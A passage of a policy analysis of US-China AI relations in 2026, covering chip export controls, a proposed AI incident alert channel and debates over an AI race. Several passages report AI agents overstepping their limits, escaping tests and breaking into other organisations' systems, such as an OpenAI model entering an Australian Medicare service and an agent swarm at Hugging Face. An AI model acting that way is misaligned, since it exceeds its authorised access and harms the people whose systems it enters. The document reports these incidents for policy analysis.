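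On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, asked governments for safeguards. Amodei suggested starting with a rule that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then working out how governments could check each other's promises. His proposal resembles Jervis's advice to divide a large bargain into small steps.

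Kratsios acknowledged people's worries about control but said they were "not a reason to pause [AI's] further development" or to create new global governance. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) also reports that the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, replied by warning against technology cliques that forced other countries to take sides. He accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". Pakistan, a founding member of the Shanghai organisation, said that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reads this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few closed models. Developing countries had made a similar complaint about the nuclear suppliers' guidelines.

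American officials saw global rules as a way for others to control American companies, while China and its partners feared that safety could become an excuse for keeping technology from them. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's more cautious tone. But a cautious tone is easy to adopt, and neither government had offered to let foreigners inspect its laboratories. Meanwhile, the two governments were discussing a narrow arrangement to notify each other of AI incidents.

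Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Council that the race between companies was "the product of choices". The companies had said they would slow down if they could. Altman told the same meeting that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. If a company can slow down on its own, its leaders cannot also claim that competition leaves them no choice. Governments that think they are in a race could face the same objection, although a government may find it harder than a company to know what its rival is doing.

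### Where officials named competition

Officials sometimes gave competition with other countries as their reason, and sometimes observers only inferred it.

| Decision | Reason officials gave | Is competition stated or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| **United States revokes and replaces the 2023 order** | Barriers to innovation; American dominance | Stated, alongside party politics |
| **United States challenges state AI laws** | A race with adversaries; the cost of conflicting rules | Stated |
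| **United States opposes global governance** | Opportunity, American leadership and distrust of central control | Stated in part |
| **EU delays its high-risk rules** | Competitiveness; unfinished technical standards | Stated, but as commercial competition |
| **EU withdraws its liability proposal** | No prospect of agreement | Inferred |
| **France broadens the Paris agenda** | Access, jobs and public benefit | Inferred |
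| **Britain refuses the Paris statement** | Unclear on governance and weak on national security | Inferred; a spokesman denied following the United States |
| **Britain renames its institute** | A focus on security risks | Inferred from its talk of growth |
| **China softens its rules on generative AI** | A balance between development and security | Inferred |
| **China founds the Shanghai organisation** | The needs of developing countries | Inferred |

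The cases where governments gave competition as their reason come from the United States and the EU. European officials worried that their companies would lose business or investment, while only the American documents describe a contest for dominance that one side will win. That argument was probably more than a slogan, because the US administration repeated it in orders, plans and speeches for almost two years, including to a Senate that was not persuaded. It may also have been an excuse, since winning a race sounds better than doing a favour for an industry.

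Race talk can also make observers miss cooperation that doesn't involve the two leading powers. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes a study of 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the G20. The study found that the bodies agreed on priorities such as accountability, data protection and help for workers, even where their methods differed. The researchers had expected them to divide along geopolitical lines. As an example of the differing methods, the Southeast Asian association ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the Asia-Pacific group APEC relies on human officials to approve its use.

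That is good evidence against a general collapse of cooperation. It is weaker evidence about frontier safety, because a country can protect workers or personal data without revealing how capable its best model is. States can also agree on priorities more easily than on a test that a national champion might fail. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would seek something firmer, a single set of global safety standards, when it leads the G20 in 2027.

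### What the EU can enforce

The EU already has a standard backed by penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers apply to American and Chinese developers as well as European ones. They took effect on schedule, a year and a half after Vance's speech, despite American complaints about European regulation.

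Europe's large market gives it some of the influence that the United States and Britain had over Japanese banks in 1987. A developer that wants European customers has to accept European rules, even if its own government opposes them. In 2025, several leading American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with these rules. Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the law.

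The Commission has yet to show how it will use its powers. The accidents of 2026 would be an obvious place to start. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models got into other organisations' systems during tests. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU could punish a developer for a dangerous product but not for an accident during testing before the product went on sale.

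## The United States and China: chip controls and safety talks, 2022 to 2026

Chinese developers depend on American technology, much as American developers depend on European customers, because the best AI chips require American designs and equipment. The United States has used this dependence mainly to keep China behind, rather than to win Chinese support for a safety standard. Meanwhile, the two governments began discussing AI's dangers, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

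| Year | Chips and minerals | Talks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| **2022** | United States restricts advanced chips and chip-making equipment | No formal talks |
| **2023** | United States tightens the limits; China requires licences to export gallium and germanium | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks |
| **2024** | United States adds high-speed memory; China bans gallium and germanium sales to American buyers | Geneva meeting; statement on nuclear weapons |
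| **2025** | China restricts rare earths; Trump allows H200 chip sales for a fee | No formal talks, but a trade truce begins |
| **2026** | United States restricts computing that Chinese companies rent abroad | New York dialogue; incident channel; Shenzhen meeting |

### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued new limits on sales to China. Companies needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, and BIS would usually refuse it. They also needed a licence to supply equipment to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, and Americans now needed permission to help such factories. The limits also covered many foreign-made chips if their makers had used American technology.

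BIS said that China was using advanced chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its own population. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason that was almost purely about relative gains. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but that in advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

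BIS had difficulty defining which chips to restrict. The first rule covered chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data connection on one of its chips and sold it in China as the A800. A year later BIS dropped the test for connection speed, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts" since then.

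### Beijing's countermeasures

Chinese leaders saw the controls as part of an attempt to hold their country down. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". China had already complained to the World Trade Organization about the controls. In May 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure not to buy from the American memory maker Micron, and in August it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and radar. In December 2024 BIS restricted the high-speed memory that AI chips need. The next day China banned sales of both metals to American buyers.

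The sharpest exchange began in late September 2025, when BIS extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of companies it had already listed. Ten days later China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, missiles and chip-making machines. Chinese officials would review case by case any use in chips of 14 nanometres or below, or in AI with military potential. Much of this copied the American rules, including their application to companies in other countries. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, and then he and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to suspend both sides' latest measures for a year.

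China also spent heavily on its own chips. A state investment fund set up in May 2024 had 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, and Huawei had already sold a phone with a Chinese-made processor more advanced than the controls were supposed to allow. Asia Times (2026) reported in July a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs would only push their companies towards self-sufficiency. That November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese chip makers were still "probably many years behind". He may be right, but the controls gave Beijing a strong reason to close the gap and to seek leverage of its own through minerals. American arms makers also need rare earths, so controls meant to make the United States safer exposed a weakness in its defences.

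### Selling the H200

The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August took a 15 percent share of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent. Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits, but the H200's processing performance was more than three times the threshold BIS set in 2023.

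The decision to allow sales of the chip to China in return for a fee is hard to explain as either defence or containment. A fee does not make a chip less dangerous in the hands of a rival's army, and a government that only wanted China to fall behind would not have allowed the sale. Supporters argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business from Huawei. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said that the idea behind selling the H20 was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

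Beijing therefore had reason to distrust American concessions as well as restrictions. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent on "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips. A customer that has lost its supply once has good reason not to rely on the seller again, as Brazil concluded about American nuclear fuel after 1974.

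### Rented chips

A Chinese company can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the older controls on physical shipments did not prevent this. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that BIS issued a rule against the practice on 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi.

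Sellers now need a licence if they know advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more. Linked data centres count as one, so operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several sites. Operators already serving Chinese companies at or above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

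BIS also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on. Many American-owned projects are exempt. But the rule also formally cancelled most of a Biden plan for worldwide licensing, including controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

The official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), states that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. Domestic politics probably affected the timing. Members of Congress had long complained about the remote-access loophole, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected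 of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

### Could China tell defence from containment?

Jervis asked whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. American officials presented the chip controls as defensive, and some evidence supports that. The 2022 rules did not restrict the ordinary chips used in phones, cars and washing machines. Sullivan later called the measures narrowly tailored and denied that they were a technology blockade. A government that only wanted to keep modern weapons from a possible enemy might have written similar rules.

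Chinese officials could point to stronger evidence on the other side. The same chips can help design missiles and train chatbots, and the controls stopped sales for both uses. The 2026 rule depends mainly on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters. Apart from an exception for commercial recommender systems, a Chinese games company renting a thousand H200s falls under the same control as a weapons laboratory. Morrison Foerster describes the long-term effort as limiting Chinese companies' ability to build frontier models "for military and civilian purposes".

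Export controls protect the United States from Chinese AI only to the extent that they make Chinese AI worse than it would otherwise be. China therefore could not separate the US motive of defending itself from the motive of holding China back.

The case therefore fits the security dilemma only in part. American officials openly wanted to slow China in this field, and Chinese officials were right to say so. The Chinese officials may have been wrong to see a plan against China's whole development. The H200 sales are evidence against such a plan, as is Bessent's remark that the United States did not want to separate the two economies and only needed to "de-risk". But even a correct view of American aims would have given China good reason to build its own chips. This is close to Fearon's point that rivals can arm heavily without misunderstanding each other.

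American officials had the same difficulty with Chinese policy. Beijing justified its rare-earth controls on national security grounds, but the licensing requirements also delayed supplies to carmakers. The H200 decision is a poor test of whether a concession could ease tensions, because American officials had promoted such sales as a way to keep China dependent.

### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The two sides announced no second round of talks before Biden left office.

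The chip controls may have prevented a second round of US-China talks on AI, since China raised them at the first opportunity. But 2024 was also an American election year, and in July China suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan, so the controls may not have been the reason.

Presidents Biden and Xi made more progress on a narrower subject when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. It required little of them, because neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision and neither could check the other's systems. The statement was valuable because it showed that the two governments could write down a common position on AI while disagreeing about chips.

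### From Beijing to New York

The second Trump administration returned to the subject in May 2026, when Trump made the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They also discussed an official dialogue on AI but did not formally agree on one, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

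Assessments of the summit differed. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals and no change in the strategic competition. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) published a more hopeful view, that the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework. The two countries still treated each other as rivals. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a White House memo that accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

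The memo objected to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of someone else's. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of doing this maliciously, probably with their government's knowledge. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. China called the accusation groundless.

Twelve days later Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng at the New York headquarters of JPMorgan. Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Greer said the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment, the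 subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024, when diplomats and security officials were responsible for the subject. That responsibility had since moved to the tariff negotiators.

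When Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two sides still confirmed the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

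### What an alert would involve

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes (2026) found in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that the public statements still did not specify the threshold for using the channel, who would staff it, or what either side should do after an alert.

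A hypothetical case shows why these gaps matter. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese electricity company. The American company has to notice and tell Washington. An official there has to decide whether the break-in is serious enough to report to Beijing, and someone in Beijing has to answer. Chinese engineers then need to know how the agents got in and whether they are still active. If the warning is too vague or never comes, China may reasonably suspect an attack. Christopher LaRoche similarly argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

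The first step, in which companies inform governments, may be the weakest. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were not open to the public. *Information Age* reported that the Australian government learned of it only in September. A fast line between governments is little use if companies take months to inform them, and Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok quote, considered the absence of private companies from the plan a serious gap.

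The details that make a warning useful to a defender, such as which weakness the agents exploited, also reveal how capable the model is and how to repeat the break-in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Even with better definitions, a government that had carried out a cyberattack might still use the channel to pass it off as an accident, and the other side would have trouble proving otherwise.

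Chinese negotiators seem to have known that much remained unsettled. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the negotiations as saying that there had been too little time for specifics. It lists what the November exchange should settle, including a common definition of a major risk, what to report and how quickly, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The last item goes beyond anything the Americans had proposed in public.

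Earlier hotlines have a discouraging record. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has sometimes refused contact as a protest, and it could do so again if an AI accident happened during a political crisis. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, more optimistic, argued that an incident channel requires both countries to admit they are vulnerable but doesn't require strategic trust, and that agreed contacts and procedures would help establish what had happened.

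### Shenzhen and the missing sentence

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent announced what he called a very important agreement that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI.

China's official account does not mention this agreement. Yang and Wang (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, that Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. They present this as Xi's view and mention no commitment on military decisions. They do report that both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, as does Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

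Official accounts of such meetings are short and selective, so China's silence is not a denial. Bessent may have described a real exchange in more definite terms than Xi would have chosen. But only the United States described an agreement, whereas both governments published the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

Bessent's own wording also varied. He first spoke of "any" military decision, then said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first version could rule out a ship's defences firing at an incoming missile without a human order, while the second might allow a swarm of drones to choose its own targets once an officer had launched the operation. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The pledge would also be very hard to verify,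 because a weapon can look the same from outside whether or not a person approves each shot.

The two governments also described much of the rest differently. The September texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, even use different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had chosen "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while China's statement kept "AI".

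| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| **Next exchange** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| **Incident channel** | Agreed; Bessent stressed swift warnings | Agreed, without details |
| **Agenda for November** | Checks before release, human authority and incident alerts, according to Bessent | Risks and benefits; state-linked commentary wanted common definitions and reporting duties |
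| **Global rules** | Trump rejects them | The UN should be the main channel |
| **Military decisions** | Agreed that humans must be involved, according to Bessent | Not mentioned; Xi wants AI under human control |

The accounts agree on the dialogue and the channel, so these are the safest points to treat as agreed between the two governments. The governments openly disagree about global rules. A foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), welcomed the bilateral talks but described the UN as the main channel. When the leaders met in Shenzhen, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same disagreement seen earlier in Washington.

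### Safety rules as a way to deny technology

On 12 September, a week before the New York talks, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower AI development for the sake of safety. He wrote that this would require cooperation with China, and he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping the chip controls. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), China's foreign ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, and the state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

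Someone worried about safety might want both chip controls and safety talks. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, a longer lead lets the leader be more careful, so chip controls can give American laboratories time for safety work, provided that they use it that way. But the controls also give China reason to believe that slowing down would leave it permanently behind. Chinese suspicion of safety proposals that included such controls was reasonable, because slowing China was an explicit part of them.

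The charge is weaker against the American government, which had not proposed a slowdown. Trump argued that regulation would let China overtake the United States. So officials in Washington and Beijing each feared that safety rules would help the other country. A single rule could hardly give each country an advantage over the other unless it slowed them in different parts of the contest. That is possible, because American companies mostly keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies hope to spread cheap open models around the world. A limit on training very large models might hurt American companies more, and a ban on releasing powerful open models would probably hurt Chinese companies.

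This is the clearest case so far of the third step in the chain, suspicion of the safety rule itself. Beijing attended the AI talks, but the invitation also drew suspicion in China. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

### Why the talks advanced while the rivalry did not ease

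The incident channel did not require either side to delay a model, open a laboratory or reveal a test score. A warning about a runaway system is useful even if it comes from a rival, as distress calls were to British and German ships. Harjani expected little to change "in terms of actually dialling back competition". The channel is therefore weak evidence that governments in a perceived race can agree on rules that would slow them down.

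Leaving chips out of the talks also helped. There had been no such understanding at Geneva, and Chinese officials had used part of that meeting to complain about American restrictions. In 2026 each government could keep its controls and still attend. Bessent's position shows how separate the two subjects had become. He led the talks with China, and BIS said that its November rule was "written by and at the direction of" his department and the National Security Council. In the interview where he described the military agreement, he also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

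Because of this separation, the talks can't address what China sees as the main threat. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told the *Straits Times* that China considered America's "zero sum" mindset the main problem in the AI competition, though he still saw room for cooperation on matters of common interest.

Trump and Xi discussed a dialogue in May 2026, before that summer's AI accidents, so the accidents were not the original reason for the talks. They more likely explain why the talks produced an incident channel rather than another general statement. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents, made the loss of control over AI agents look like a practical problem. The best-known accidents so far have involved American models, which may also have made it easier for Beijing to accept a system in which Washington would often give the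 warnings.

Both leaders also wanted to protect their trade truce. It was due to expire on 10 November, along with China's suspension of its rare-earth controls, but in September they extended the truce by two months. The Americans wanted rare earths and sales of coal and farm goods. Trump's party then lost heavily in the midterm elections, including in farming states, giving him another reason to want a deal. The Chinese wanted lower tariffs and a calmer relationship. In Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), Xi speaks of cooperation as the mainstay and of "moderate competition". An agreement on AI let both leaders show progress while giving up little.

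This is probably the best explanation for the timing, since trade negotiators ran the talks and the leaders' meetings set their deadlines. This arrangement also makes the channel fragile, because if the truce collapses, the officials responsible for AI incidents will also be fighting over tariffs.

### The November exchange and the Miami summit

The next AI exchange was due in November, but by 5 December neither government appears to have announced that it took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published in China on 24 November, still described it as planned for that month. Officials may have met quietly around the Shenzhen summit, or the exchange may have been delayed. A delay of a few weeks would mean little by itself, but it would matter more if the channel's threshold, staff and duties were still undefined when the next serious accident happened.

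Gilad Abiri proposed in the commentary that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be a much harder subject than incident alerts, because it could delay a product and might require someone to look at test results. Bessent had also put pre-release checks on the American agenda, so at least some people in both countries wanted to discuss them.

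Trump and Xi were expected to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) gives 10 January 2027 as the new end of the truce, which left the leaders less than a month after Miami to extend it again. They also had to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country. Their meeting had threatened to overshadow the summit since July, when *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said the United States had hollowed out the wider agenda. Neither government had publicly promised a further agreement on AI at the summit.

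## Does the belief in a race cause the loss of cooperation?

By November 2026 the American and Chinese governments both treated AI as a contest, but they were preparing to warn each other about accidents. So believing in a race doesn't rule out all cooperation, though it could make the more demanding kinds harder. Some researchers have long argued that talk of a race does harm even if nobody is racing.

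In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge suggested that officials who think they are racing have little patience for the slow, open discussion that good rules need, and may start a real race by preparing for an imagined one. A real race would add pressure to cut corners on safety, and a victory could leave one country or company with too much power. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of guidelines for AI developers, repeats the argument that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation less likely. Both papers argue for these effects but do not measure them.

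### Is there a race?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (May 2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh disputed the story that China is racing the United States to build superintelligence and dominate the world with it. He concluded that this story was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a passage that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes with approval. He also feared that the story could come true, since China might start racing if it thought the United States was.

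His criticism is narrow. He doesn't deny that the two countries compete, and he thinks it "plausible" that AI will one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, according to extracts in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*.

Much of the evidence concerns the Chinese government's plans. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to spread AI through existing industries. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and it has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. Chinese companies also spend far less. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put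 $13 billion into OpenAI. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke concluded that there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies.

Published plans are imperfect evidence, because a government with a secret project would be unlikely to announce it. Some Chinese statements also sound competitive. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy "the high ground" in critical AI technologies, and the head of Alibaba has called AGI his company's main objective. The AI+ framework itself describes AI as "a new focus of international competition", according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*.

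Much of the disagreement is about what winning means. The two countries clearly compete for customers, chips and military uses of AI. Seeing this as a contest that one side can win for good requires further beliefs, which Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI will soon do its own research, a small lead will then grow until nobody can close it, and the leader will be able to disarm everyone else. The AI's owners must also be able to control it.

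Some of Trump's advisers rejected part of this. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the administration's chief AI official, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise sees no clear end point to the race. If winning means gaining market share, the winner's advantage is modest and the loser can survive coming second, so a government has less reason to refuse a safety rule than its talk of dominance suggests.

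### The case for staying ahead

People who want the United States to race don't need to show that China is already racing. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), an influential version of their case, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that once AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far more capable ones. The more capable systems might defeat even a nuclear-armed state, and a dictatorship that owned them might never fall. He also argued that China could join the race late and still be a formidable opponent.

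Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would make AI safer. A country that is well ahead can use part of its lead to spend extra months making its systems safe, but a country in a close race can't. The *Racing to the Precipice* model supports this claim. In his account, the United States would offer China a deal once its own victory was certain, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share AI's peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. On this argument, a careful country that holds back without such a lead may let a careless one win, especially if nobody can check what the careless one is doing.

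Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work. Like Katzke and Futerman, they warn that China might attack first and that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home. They add that a lead makes AI safer only if the government that holds it uses some of it for safety, which they doubt the Trump administration would do. The last objection seems the most serious, because the case for racing depends on the leader being the careful one, and the best-known AI accidents of 2026 involved American models.

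Dario Amodei of Anthropic has drawn different conclusions from the race at different times. In 2023 he told the Senate that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. In 2024 he proposed an alliance of democracies that would grow quickly while denying its rivals chips. In a September 2026 essay, he wanted slower development and cooperation with China as well as chip controls. He still believed in the race, but his view of the danger, or of what cooperation could achieve, seems to have changed.

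Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also combined the two ideas. Transformer quotes an earlier post in which he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was another country setting the global standard. In November 2026 he still wanted American laboratories to stay ahead while he led the talks on accident warnings. He could support those warnings while giving up little, because they would slow nobody down. Amodei's proposal would require giving up much more, and neither government adopted it.

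### Must a country drop its rules to win?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether a country that wants to win the race should give up its safety rules, leaving aside whether the race is real. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters hold that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from rules. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if technological leads last, rules slow developers down enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hurried development takes away.

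On the first premise, he cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which shows the American lead over China shrinking quickly.

| Comparison of the best American and Chinese models | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers** | 9.3% (January 2024) | 1.7% (February 2025) |
| **MMLU, an exam covering many subjects** | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) |
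| **MATH, a set of mathematics problems** | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) |

The gap closed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and, in 2024, nearly twelve times as much private investment. Abiri attributes this to falling costs, published models and researchers who change jobs. In two years, the price of running a model of a given ability fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process).

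These figures overstate the convergence. A model can't score more than 100 percent on an exam, so once the leader is near the top, the runner-up catches up almost automatically. Votes on chatbot answers are also a poor measure of whether a model can do research or find flaws in software. By December 2026, the best downloadable Chinese models were some months behind the best public American ones, and American laboratories had stronger unreleased models. A lag in months can't be compared directly with the percentages above, but it suggests that the United States still had a short lead.

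Past cases of rivals catching up may also be a poor guide to the future if AI accelerates its own development, as Aschenbrenner expected. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In an early pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. That hasn't happened yet, but the possibility remains the best reason to doubt Abiri's first argument.

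Fast copying also poses a problem for Abiri's argument. If a rival can match a dangerous model within months, there is little point in giving up safety for a short lead. But strict rules in one country would protect people only until a developer elsewhere catches up, so the rules need to be international.

On the second premise, Abiri argues that good regulation often helps innovation by reducing uncertainty. His support comes largely from environmental law, including a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. AI companies may differ from carmakers, and the effect surely depends on the rule. Suppose a country leads by six months and a test delays each new model by two weeks. If developers can work on the next model during the test, the country loses about a thirteenth of its lead once. If they have to wait, and they release four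 models a year, it loses almost a third of its original lead every year. A duty to report accidents would cause much less delay than the test in either case.

The third premise is the hardest to test. Abiri expects hurried development to spread tools for cyberattacks first, then help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Supporters of racing can reply that a country without the best AI would face the same threats with weaker defences. Nobody can measure either risk well. But under the Regulation Sacrifice, speed is worth more than *any* rule, so one useful rule that barely slows development is enough to refute it. This view is also more extreme than American policy, since the administration's plan included government tests of frontier models.

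### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI provided some evidence in 2026 on whether a competitor can slow down without falling too far behind. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

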